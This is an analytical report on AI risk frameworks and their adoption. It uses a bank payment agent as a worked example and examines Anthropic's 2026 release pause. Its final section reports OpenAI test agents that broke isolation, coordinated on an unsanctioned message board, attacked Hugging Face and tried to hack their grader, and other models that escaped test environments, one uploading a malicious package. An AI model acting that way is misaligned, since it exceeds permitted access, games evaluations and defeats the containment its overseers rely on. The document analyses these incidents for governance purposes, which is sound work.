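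NIST does accept that some risks are too high. *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes its advice that in such cases "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. A 6% chance of losing $5 million does not clearly fit any of them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a standard for authorising AI systems, says more generally that an organisation can comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

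ISO/IEC 42001 adds records and audits. For the payment agent, the bank would record its risk criteria, its estimates, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for choosing them. The safeguards and reasons would also go into its statement of applicability. An internal auditor could then check whether the right person had approved recent changes to the agent.

As with the hospital's limit on missed cancers, the audit would not show whether $33,000 a month is too much. An auditor could certify both a bank that accepts up to $50,000 a month and one that accepts only $20,000.

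The agent would probably fall near the top of the OCC's risk tiers because it moves money by itself, but the OCC also leaves the bank to set the limit. The framework from the underlying model's developer would help even less, since frontier safety frameworks concern harms far larger than a $5 million theft.

### The bank's own rules

The bank therefore writes an internal standard for the agent.

| Rule | What the bank decides |
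|---|---|
| **Payment limits** | An employee must approve any payment above $1,000; the agent can send at most $250,000 an hour in total |
| **Test before release** | 30,000 simulated payments without a mistake |
| **Release conditions** | An expected loss of at most $15,000 a month, and at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $1 million in one incident |
| **Power to stop the agent** | Anyone on the payments desk can stop it; only the chief risk officer can restart it |

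Without the payment limits, the agent fails both release conditions, because its expected loss is $33,000 a month and it has a 6% chance per year of losing $5 million. With the hourly limit of $250,000, an attacker who takes over the agent can steal at most $500,000 if staff detect the takeover and stop the agent within two hours. The limit also leaves room for busy periods, because the agent normally sends about $110,000 an hour if payments average $400.

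The bank assumes that an attacker would get around the limit one time in ten. The expected loss from takeovers is then 0.5% × (0.9 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $5 million) = $4,750 a month. Adding the $8,000 from mistakes gives $12,750, and the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year falls to about 0.6%. Both figures are acceptable under the bank's rules.

The assumption of one failure in ten depends on where the bank enforces the limit. If the agent checks its own payments, an attacker who controls the agent can probably switch the check off. If a separate payment system does the checking, the attacker has to break into that as well. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that NIST's guidance and the ISO/IEC standards do not directly answer questions such as where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe action, or what evidence someone would need to replay a disputed action. *Policy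 Cards* (2025) proposes writing such rules in a form that software can read and linking each rule to measurable evidence. This could help the bank verify that a limit exists and works, though someone still has to choose the $250,000 figure.

If the agent makes no mistakes in 30,000 payments, the engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most one in 10,000, because an agent with exactly that rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time. But an agent ten times better would still fail about one time in four, so the bank needs a rule on retesting. The rule should limit the number of retests, because almost any agent would eventually pass if engineers could keep repeating the test.

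These rules let an engineer build, test and stop the agent, and they are the only part of the bank's paperwork it can use to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They are also the easiest part to weaken. If the bank had set its release conditions at $50,000 a month and a 10% chance of a large loss, it could have released the agent with no payment limits.

### What practitioners found missing

Developers of AI agents often have safeguards but no good way to tell how well they work. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk, with its causes and preventive controls on the left and its consequences and protective controls on the right. For the payment agent, a hidden instruction would go on the left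 with a filter to catch it, and the theft of $500,000 would go on the right with the hourly limit.

Fourteen of the 35 developers validated their agents' actions, eleven filtered the data going in or out, nine controlled what the agents could access, and seven required a person to confirm or revise actions. The developers lacked reliable ways to test whether these measures worked. Nine developers said agents were too new for organisations to have established practices, resources, expertise or clear responsibilities. A developer whose agent handled bank transactions sensibly wanted to protect "every step" from malicious instructions, but without a test, the developer can't tell a board whether the protection fails one time in ten or one time in 1,000.

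Twelve developers also described a trade-off between safeguards and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned extra engineering work. The bank's approval rule would add work too. If 2% of payments exceed $1,000, employees have to approve 4,000 a month. At three minutes each, that takes 200 hours, and at $40 an hour it costs $8,000, as much as the bank expects to lose from all the agent's mistakes. The rule may still be worthwhile because it makes theft harder, but an engineer shouldn't have to decide that alone.

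Responsibility was often unclear in practice. Fifteen developers described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said that he could make the system as reproducible as possible and that anything beyond this was "the organization's responsibility". That may be a fair division of work, but only if someone in the organisation has accepted responsibility for the remaining risks.

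All 35 developers worked for IBM, as did the three researchers who coded the interviews, though the researchers developed the themes with outside colleagues. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well IBM's ethics board and governance tools covered agents. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what developers knew about and could use than of what IBM had written down.

A much smaller study, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), describes a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner at a start-up that makes tools for industrial workers. The company already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The participants considered 14 requirements based on the EU AI Act and placed their ideas for meeting them on a chart of impact against effort. They put formal risk management in the high-effort, low-impact corner,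 along with technical documentation and data governance.

The developers already looked for risks when they tested and debugged their code, and they thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. They were much keener on keeping logs, because logs would help them trace errors that customers reported. One of the actions after the workshop was to tell the team about the company's ISO/IEC 42001 risk management, which suggests that the certified process had not fully reached the people building the product.

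The workshop cannot show how common this is. It involved eight people, the company's products were not high-risk under the Act, and Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher. Risk management may still be useful despite its low rating, since its benefits may go mostly to people outside the team. But the low rating is a practical reason to connect the process to work that engineers value. For example, the log that lets the bank's engineers diagnose a mistaken payment can also supply the monthly count for the board.

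Other surveys found similar frustration with turning requirements into tasks. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) asked 15 practitioners 58 questions about the EU AI Act and found that they handled compliance largely by hand and lacked well-organised evidence for checking it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed software developers about the tools they wanted, and 14.2% described compliance work as draining. One complained that security staff were "never leaving clear actionable steps to complying", though this was about security and compliance in general, not AI frameworks specifically.

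Auditors check compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, every year, and companies must monitor themselves in between. An interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) objected to using the standard for AI because it assesses an organisation at a single point in time. That somewhat overstates the problem, but the developer of the bank's model could still update it the day after an audit. The bank would then need to rerun its 30,000 payments without waiting for the next audit.

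None of these studies compared engineers who used different frameworks, so they can't show which kind produces safer systems. They found fairly consistently that engineers want tests that work, specific steps and someone responsible for the decision.

### Appetite, tolerance and the risk register

A board usually starts with its risk appetite, a broad statement of how much and what types of risk the organisation will take to achieve its aims. The bank's board might accept small, frequent losses in exchange for faster payments, but not a loss that would make customers doubt the bank. The risk tolerance turns this into limits that staff can check, in this case $15,000 a month and a 1% chance per year of losing more than $1 million. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* uses both kinds of statement to define what leaders expect from the people who manage risks.

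Staff then record each risk in a risk register, which lists how likely the risk is, how much harm it would do, what the organisation is doing about it and who is responsible for it.

| | Mistaken payments | Takeover of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | 20 a month | 0.5% a month |
| **Loss each time, before safeguards** | $400 | $5 million |
| **Expected monthly loss, before safeguards** | $8,000 | $25,000 |
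| **Main safeguard** | Test before release | Hourly payment limit |
| **Expected monthly loss, after safeguards** | $8,000 | $4,750 |
| **Owner** | Head of payments | Head of security |
| **Tell the chief risk officer if** | There are 30 mistakes in a month | Anyone gets past the agent's filters |

A board also needs the register to list the likelihood and size of each loss separately, because expected loss alone doesn't show how large a single loss could be. After safeguards, mistakes cost the bank more on average than takeovers, so a list sorted by expected loss would put mistakes first, even though only a takeover could cost the bank millions in one afternoon.

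NIST's October 2026 draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), covers how such registers reach the board. It explains the value of using them as input to an enterprise risk profile, which gives senior leaders a single view of the organisation's main risks. NIST's announcement of the draft lists "super intelligence" as an area of technology risk, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. The revision recognises several ways to quantify risk within and across these areas, so the bank could report the payment agent's risk in dollars and a risk to its own reputation on a different scale. Comments on the draft closed on 7 December.

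When the bank adds up its risks, it has to record which ones share a cause. Suppose it has four such agents, each with the same 0.5% monthly chance of a $5 million takeover before safeguards. If the takeovers are independent, the bank has about a 21% chance of at least one in a year, and would then probably lose $5 million. If all four agents share a flaw that lets an attacker take them over together, the chance is only 6% but the loss is $20 million. Both cases have the same expected loss, $100,000 a month, and would look the same as four separate lines in a risk register.

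The draft follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A bank that has organised its AI work under Map, Measure and Manage would have to match the two sets of functions. This is mostly clerical work, but the bank could overlook mistaken payments, because they involve no attacker and may not look like a cybersecurity risk.

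NIST (2026) also released a draft *Information Security Handbook* for executives in October, the first revision since 2006. The draft summarises subjects such as governance, risk management, training and incident response, explains how NIST's main frameworks relate to each other, and refers readers to other publications for technical detail. A director could use it to prepare questions about an attacker taking over the payment agent. It would probably be less useful for judging the agent's ordinary mistakes, because its subject is information security.

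### When to escalate

Escalation means passing a risk to someone with more authority. It works best if staff agree on the trigger beforehand, because people under pressure can usually find a reason to wait. Key risk indicators are measurements that can warn of a growing risk, such as the monthly count of mistaken payments. NIST (2022) includes them among the tools for managing technology risk.

With an average of 20 mistakes a month, the bank would reach its trigger of 30 by chance about once in four years. If the error rate doubled, the bank would reach the trigger in the first month about 96% of the time. A lower trigger would detect smaller increases but cause more false alarms, and staff who get one every few months may stop taking them seriously.

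Escalating to the board is too slow when someone takes over the agent. Even at its normal rate, the agent sends $110,000 an hour, and a board might meet every two months. The directors have to delegate the power to stop the agent in advance. They also have to accept that an employee will sometimes stop it for no good reason, which could delay several hundred payments an hour. It is reasonable to make the agent easy to stop and hard to restart, because a short delay usually costs much less than a theft.

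### What directors receive and ask for

Boards discuss AI much more often than they set metrics for management's reports on it. In the US National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 62% of 146 respondents said their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI. About half said their board had assessed its risks, and 36% said it had adopted an AI governance framework. Only 6%, or nine respondents, said their board had set metrics for management's reports. Without metrics, management might tell a board that has a framework that the payment agent is under control, but not report how many payments went wrong.

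More recent surveys suggest that boards still lack good information about AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), based on about 600 directors of US public companies, found that boards were still developing the skills, information flows and practices they need to govern AI. According to PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 71% of directors named AI as the main skill their board should strengthen. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports that boards don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategy. Better reports would probably help even directors with little technical knowledge, since a result such as "30 mistakes against an expected 20" needs little explanation.

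NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found that directors wanted risk reports with forward-looking information on emerging trends. Almost all of the 192 respondents were independent directors. In a separate survey of more than 200 directors, Corporate Board Member's *New Research* found that only about 12% described their meetings as mostly forward-looking, and fewer than half regularly received up-to-date operating figures between meetings.

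For the payment agent, a forecast would help the board more than a live feed. Payments staff need to see problems within minutes, but directors can't do much with hourly figures. Suppose the bank plans to double the agent's workload to 400,000 payments a month. At the same error rate, mistakes alone would cost $16,000 a month, which exceeds the $15,000 limit. A forecast would let the board decide beforehand whether to raise the limit, require a better agent or cancel the expansion.

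Boards and top executives can learn of AI incidents without their companies changing much in response. *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) reports on an IBM survey of 3,221 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in eight European and Middle Eastern countries. 80% said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Only 40% of companies that had an incident changed their AI governance policies or management systems afterwards.

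The 40% is hard to interpret. Some incidents, such as one misdirected $400 refund, don't justify a new policy, and an incident that reached a top executive may never have reached the board. IBM also sells AI governance software, so it benefits if companies think they need more of it.

The answers on responsibility are more worrying. Although 98% of the executives said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, they disagreed on who should answer for an agent's harmful actions. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. To prepare for wider use of agents, 29% said they needed the authority to stop agents immediately across the company. A company can apparently assign responsibility for AI risk in general without deciding who would stop a particular agent.

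### Why both readers need both kinds of document

The common summary that general frameworks are for boards and specific ones are for engineers leaves out what each reader needs most, but it is partly true. A director can read NIST's four functions in an afternoon and use them to check whether the bank has overlooked anything, while an engineer can't program a payment limit from the statement that executives own decisions about AI risk.

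A board with only a general framework can check that the bank has a process, but not whether the agent is within its limits. For that, the board needs the specific figures of $15,000 a month and 1% a year. The directors don't have to choose the test or understand the filters, but if they never approve a number, an engineer or product manager will in effect choose one by releasing the agent.

An engineer needs some of the general material, especially on who may accept a risk. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) tested this part of NIST's framework with simulated staff at a lender. A language model played four roles and applied the framework to three difficult situations, such as a possible bias in lending. Half of the 120 responses concerned a model that scores loan applicants, and half concerned an AI assistant that helps employees assess loans.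 A language model then scored the responses.

Every response got full marks for understanding the role and for turning NIST's language into suitable tasks. The roles differed much more in whether a problem reached someone who could act on it and whether that person's decision got back to the staff who had to carry it out.

| Simulated role | Responses with a strong connection to authority (of 30) |
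|---|---|
| **Enterprise executive** | 30 |
| **Line executive** | 19 |
| **Middle manager** | 6 |
| **System owner** | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski make clear that these results are not evidence of how real employees behave. The gap between roles also comes partly from the design, because executives have authority by definition and the scoring rewarded a connection to authority. The simulation is more useful for locating a weak point: a system owner, often the first to notice a problem, can follow NIST's framework competently and still have no way to get a decision made.

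The simulation also points to a problem with the bank's approval rule. In one situation, employees came to rely too heavily on the AI system and drifted from the intended way of working. None of the 20 responses about this problem with the AI assistant earned full marks for plausibly reducing the risk. An employee who approves 4,000 payments a month could also stop reading them, and the approval rule would then no longer be a real check. The bank could test for this by adding a few false payments each month and counting how many the employees catch.

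Company frameworks can describe dangerous capabilities in detail and still be vague about who is responsible for decisions, as SaferAI's low scores for governance show. The bank's standard avoids this by stating both the limit and who can accept an exception. If an engineer finds that the error rate has risen to one in 5,000, the expected loss from mistakes is $16,000 a month, which is above the limit. The engineer can stop the agent and take the figure to the chief risk officer, who can keep the agent switched off or ask the board to accept more risk.

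## Who has adopted the frameworks, and what changed

The bank with the payment agent could truthfully say it "uses" NIST's framework after spending an afternoon matching its existing rules to the text, or after spending a year testing agents and holding some back. People call both adoption, but most published figures measure something closer to the first, and they give little evidence on whether any framework has reduced harm.

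### Five things people call adoption

| Meaning | What it would look like at the bank | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Citing** | Managers name NIST's framework in the bank's AI policy | A survey answer or public statement |
| **Mapping** | Staff match existing controls to the 72 subcategories | The completed mapping |
| **Carrying out** | Engineers run the 30,000 test payments and hold back an agent that fails | Test results, stopped releases, records of who decided |
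| **Certification** | An auditor finds that the bank meets ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate from an accredited certifier, with its scope |
| **Lower risk** | The bank loses less to mistakes and theft than it otherwise would have | A comparison with similar agents that do not follow the framework |

A company doesn't have to go through these in order. The bank could test its agent well without citing any framework. It could also complete the mapping and change nothing, because linking the $1,000 approval rule to a subcategory in a spreadsheet doesn't make the rule stricter. Mapping is still useful if staff find a subcategory that none of the bank's practices match and then fill the gap.

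### What the surveys count

The best recent figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, excluding China, what had influenced their organisations' decisions on responsible AI. In 2025, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named NIST's framework. Larger shares named EU laws, with 60% citing the data protection regulation and 43% the AI Act.

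Other surveys used different wording. The *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the accounting firm EY, gives figures from 2023. AuditBoard, which sells risk management software, and BSI, which sells certification, have also published figures.

| Survey | What respondents said about their organisation | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
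|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | It uses the framework to manage AI risk | 42% | – |
| AuditBoard | It is aligning with the framework | 49% | – |
| Stanford HAI | The document influenced its decisions on responsible AI | 33% | 36% |
| BSI | It is taking steps to align with the standard | – | 26% |

The figures of 42%, 49% and 33% for NIST's framework come from different questions put to different people, so they don't show whether its use rose or fell. A bank that had done only the mapping could truthfully tell AuditBoard that it was aligning with the framework and tell Stanford that the framework had not influenced any decision. AuditBoard and BSI also benefit if companies believe that their competitors are already aligning. About a third of the organisations in the broadest survey say each document has influenced them, which is evidence of citing and perhaps of mapping.

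### The Fortune 500 figure

Some people also claim that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest US companies by revenue) use NIST's AI framework. This figure has no known source, so readers can't tell who was surveyed, when, or what counted as "use".

Such a range could have come from a real survey or from a guess. If researchers had chosen about 80 of the 500 companies at random and half had said yes, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 40% to 60%. Nobody can check the figure against a register, because companies don't have to tell NIST that they use a voluntary framework. Someone may also have confused the AI framework with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has been available since 2014. A director who sees the figure in a board paper should ask for the survey question and ignore the figure if nobody can produce it.

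Schellman, a firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, surveyed 525 professionals in the United States and announced that 74% of enterprises say they are audit-ready for AI but "only 27% actually are" (Schellman, 2026). The 27% are respondents who described their AI governance programmes as fully mature. Both figures are therefore self-assessments, and a company can pass an audit with a programme that is far from mature.

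### Counting certificates

ISO's main yearly survey of certificates did not yet cover the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2024. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists sixteen other management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality with 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security with 96,709. The AI standard had been out for only a year, and the rules for its certifiers did not appear until 2025.

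The number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 was probably still low in early 2026. In April, BSI (2026) said that only a small number had certification. An online glossary entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, dates the first hundred certifications to early 2026. This is only a rough indication, but if it is approximately right, information security certificates outnumber AI ones by hundreds to one. Auditors have therefore checked very few of the 36% of organisations that cite ISO/IEC 42001.

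Even a good count of certificates would be hard to interpret because they differ widely in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate covering four AI services in November 2024, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A start-up with one product might have a certificate that covers its whole business. Each would count as one certificate, although AWS's would give no assurance to a customer using a service outside those four.

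Some certificates may not be worth counting. BSI (2025) raised concerns about a "wild west" of unchecked AI audits when it announced its accreditation by UKAS in November 2025 (two months before the date Saxton gives). BSI sells accredited audits, so it has a commercial interest in that warning. But false certificates are a real problem in other fields. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2024) estimated that its certificate database team was detecting 20,000 fakes a year across all standards. The database held only about half of the world's 2.4 million accredited certificates at the time, and IAF made participation mandatory from October 2024. A hospital or bank that receives an AI certificate from a supplier should look it up in the database and read its scope.

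### Published frontier frameworks

Adoption is easiest to count for frontier safety frameworks because there are few developers and the documents are public. Twenty companies had promised a framework by December 2025, when METR counted twelve that had published theirs. Later counts will partly measure legal compliance, since California has required its largest frontier developers to have a framework since January 2026.

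A published framework is stronger evidence than a survey answer because anyone can read what the company has promised, but it doesn't show that the company has kept those promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the test report its framework called for. A published framework also doesn't mean that outsiders can compare test results. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine common benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two, whereas almost all the developers reported results on the usual benchmarks of general ability. Stanford notes that developers also run internal tests they don't publish in a comparable form.

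Company reports can be very long and still leave out what a reader most needs. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that, in the company's model documentation and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### From documents to daily practice

There is less evidence on whether organisations carry out their frameworks, and it is less favourable. In *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and related professions, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some of them probably work in privacy or audit and would not be responsible for halting one, so the share of organisations with no way to stop their systems is likely lower. Even a delay could be expensive for the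 bank, though, because under the payment limit an attacker can take $250,000 for every hour that staff spend finding out who may stop the agent.

Organisations are adopting AI policies faster than they are developing ways to check them. According to ISACA (2026), 38% of respondents reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, while 25% had no active policy. In Stanford's survey, only 11% had no responsible AI policy, which again shows how much the results depend on the sample and the question. In a survey covered by Treasury & Risk (2025), 61% said a lack of tangible metrics made it difficult to report on AI governance, and 55% said their organisation had not yet fully established AI risk management.

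In Stanford's survey, 74% of organisations also called inaccurate output a relevant risk, and 71% were actively mitigating it. The gap was wider for autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, which 44% called a relevant risk but only 29% were mitigating. At least a third of the organisations that considered this risk relevant therefore did not report mitigating it. The average organisation scored 2.3 on the survey's four-point maturity scale, where level 2 means that it is still integrating its practices and level 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place.

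### Whether risk has fallen

In Stanford's survey, 25% of respondents said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% in 2024. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years. An organisation can record a fall only if it had incidents in the first year, so if the two samples were similar, not many more than 8% could have measured one. Most of the 25% were probably comparing with an earlier period or with what they thought would have happened without the policies. The question also covered responsible AI policies in general, so the answers can't be used to separate the effects of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and companies' own rules.

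The other incident figures worsened. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Organisations were also using more AI, and some may have become better at noticing when it went wrong, so these figures don't show that the policies failed.

None of these surveys compares outcomes at organisations that follow a framework with outcomes at similar organisations that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult, partly because better record-keeping can make a useful framework look harmful. Suppose a framework cuts a bank's real incidents from ten a year to seven, while better logging raises the share that staff notice from 50% to 90%. Recorded incidents would rise from five a year to 6.3, even though fewer occurred.

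Companies also choose whether to adopt a framework. A bank whose agents move money has more reason to adopt one than a firm that uses AI to summarise meetings, and it would probably have more serious incidents with or without a framework. Comparing the two would mostly measure the difference between their businesses. Careful companies may also adopt earlier, which would bias the comparison in the frameworks' favour.

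Measuring whether a framework reduces incidents also requires a large sample. If 8% of organisations have an incident in a year and a framework reduces this to 6%, researchers would need about 2,500 organisations that use the framework and 2,500 that don't for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This approach does not work for catastrophic risks, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to compare.

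Companies could produce better evidence themselves. A bank with forty similar AI agents could apply its new rules to twenty chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. If it monitored both groups the same way from the start, and regularly inserted a few false payments to see how many each group let through, it could compare them fairly without waiting for real thefts. The result would apply to that bank's rules, and another bank might interpret the same framework differently.

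Individual decisions are also evidence of what the frameworks changed. When a company pauses a release or has a serious incident, outsiders can ask whether a written rule caused the decision, only permitted it, or didn't address it. Two cases from 2026 are documented well enough to attempt this.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays at once, and some news reports treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on releases. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

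Separately from the release pause, Anthropic delayed its next frontier Claude model by six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The release pause has no end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Models already on sale were unaffected.

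The release pause is consistent with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy probably did not require it. Under the policy, Anthropic will keep or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on requests. Holding back a stronger model because the filters are too weak for it fits that plan. But the policy sets no figure for how well the filters must perform. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", which describes a judgement by the company. Johnson also reports that hacking was among the worries, and the policy's thresholds don't cover it.

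The reason for the training delay is less clear, but Anthropic's policy most likely permitted it and did not cause it. Anthropic had announced earlier in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, which might have triggered its conditional commitment to delay development when it is well ahead of its competitors. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards legislation Amodei would like to see. This description would be odd if Anthropic thought the commitment applied, although a company could call anything it does under its own policy voluntary. The policy has also said since April that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances.

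The version that Anthropic replaced in February would have required something similar, because it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The pause is therefore some evidence for the company's claim that a more flexible policy need not lead to careless conduct. The old promise would matter more when the pause ends. Anthropic would then have had to maintain that its safeguards were adequate before it resumed, which outsiders could have disputed. Now it can resume once it is satisfied with its progress. Anthropic would have judged its own safeguards in either case, but outsiders can't dispute whether it is satisfied.

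The pause also tests the argument that one company cannot usefully slow down alone. In June, Anthropic stopped short of calling for an immediate unilateral pause because a pause by one company would mainly change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). By November it had accepted delays without a matching promise from anyone else. Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, so the company has not reversed its position, but it has shown that a short delay is possible under competition. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence of the long-term cost, since the loss of customers to competitors would take months to show up in revenue.

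Something other than the policy may have caused the delays. Amodei said that no particular safety or security incident had triggered them. But in September he had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress, and Ball reports that his reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Public pressure may have contributed too. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers who had broken with the company. Outsiders can't separate these influences, and people inside the company might not be able to either.

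Some of the changes are concrete enough to count as implementation. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to an employee's, which is more than the limited external review its policy requires. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed that the whole industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

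Critics think all of this is far from enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that other companies gain much by copying Anthropic's practices if those practices are inadequate. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum risk, so it can't be used to judge whether six weeks is enough.

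### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was evaluating their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information on how OpenAI would score the evaluation. In Ball's summary of Amodei's September essay, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader.

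No written rule required OpenAI to run the test with such weak isolation. Its Preparedness Framework depends on tests of this kind, but most of the framework's safeguards apply once a model reaches a threshold. They mainly limit what users can do with the model after release and make it harder for outsiders to steal it, whereas the danger in July came from inside the test.

The closest relevant rule was the one in dispute since February, on safeguards against models that deceive or undermine their developer. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the framework did not cover the agents until someone established that they could work independently for long periods, whereas under the Midas Project's, it already required the safeguards. Even if the safeguards had been in place, they might not have prevented the attack, because they were not designed for hundreds of agents sharing information with one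 another.

A better rule would have set the level of isolation before the test, based on the worst the agents might plausibly be able to do, because a threshold that triggers containment only after an evaluation can't protect anyone during it. In August, by contrast, OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold. The written threshold did change OpenAI's conduct in that case, and similar controls in July would have made the break-in more difficult.

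Government guidance arrived too late to help. NIST and the two US security agencies held their workshop on incidents of this kind in May and published their ten practices in October. Two of the recommended controls, limiting communication between agents and restricting network access to approved destinations, address almost exactly what went wrong between those dates. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would have required OpenAI to assess the risks of its tests, but the standard has no specific rule on isolating agents.

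The incident's effect on the rules is clearer than any effect the rules had on it. OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework at the time, cited the incident in August when it linked the pace of its work to new safeguards. The incident also appears to have influenced a competitor, judging by the reasons Amodei gave in his September essay.

Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped internal testing environments over the summer. In one case, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all published frontier frameworks, so publishing one does not prevent such escapes.

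A company that runs more tests has more chances to record an escape, so recorded escapes alone don't show that the frameworks made no difference. If one developer has four escapes in two million hours of agent testing and another has one in 100,000 hours, the first has more incidents but one-fifth the rate. Outsiders could make that comparison only if developers published their testing hours along with their incidents.
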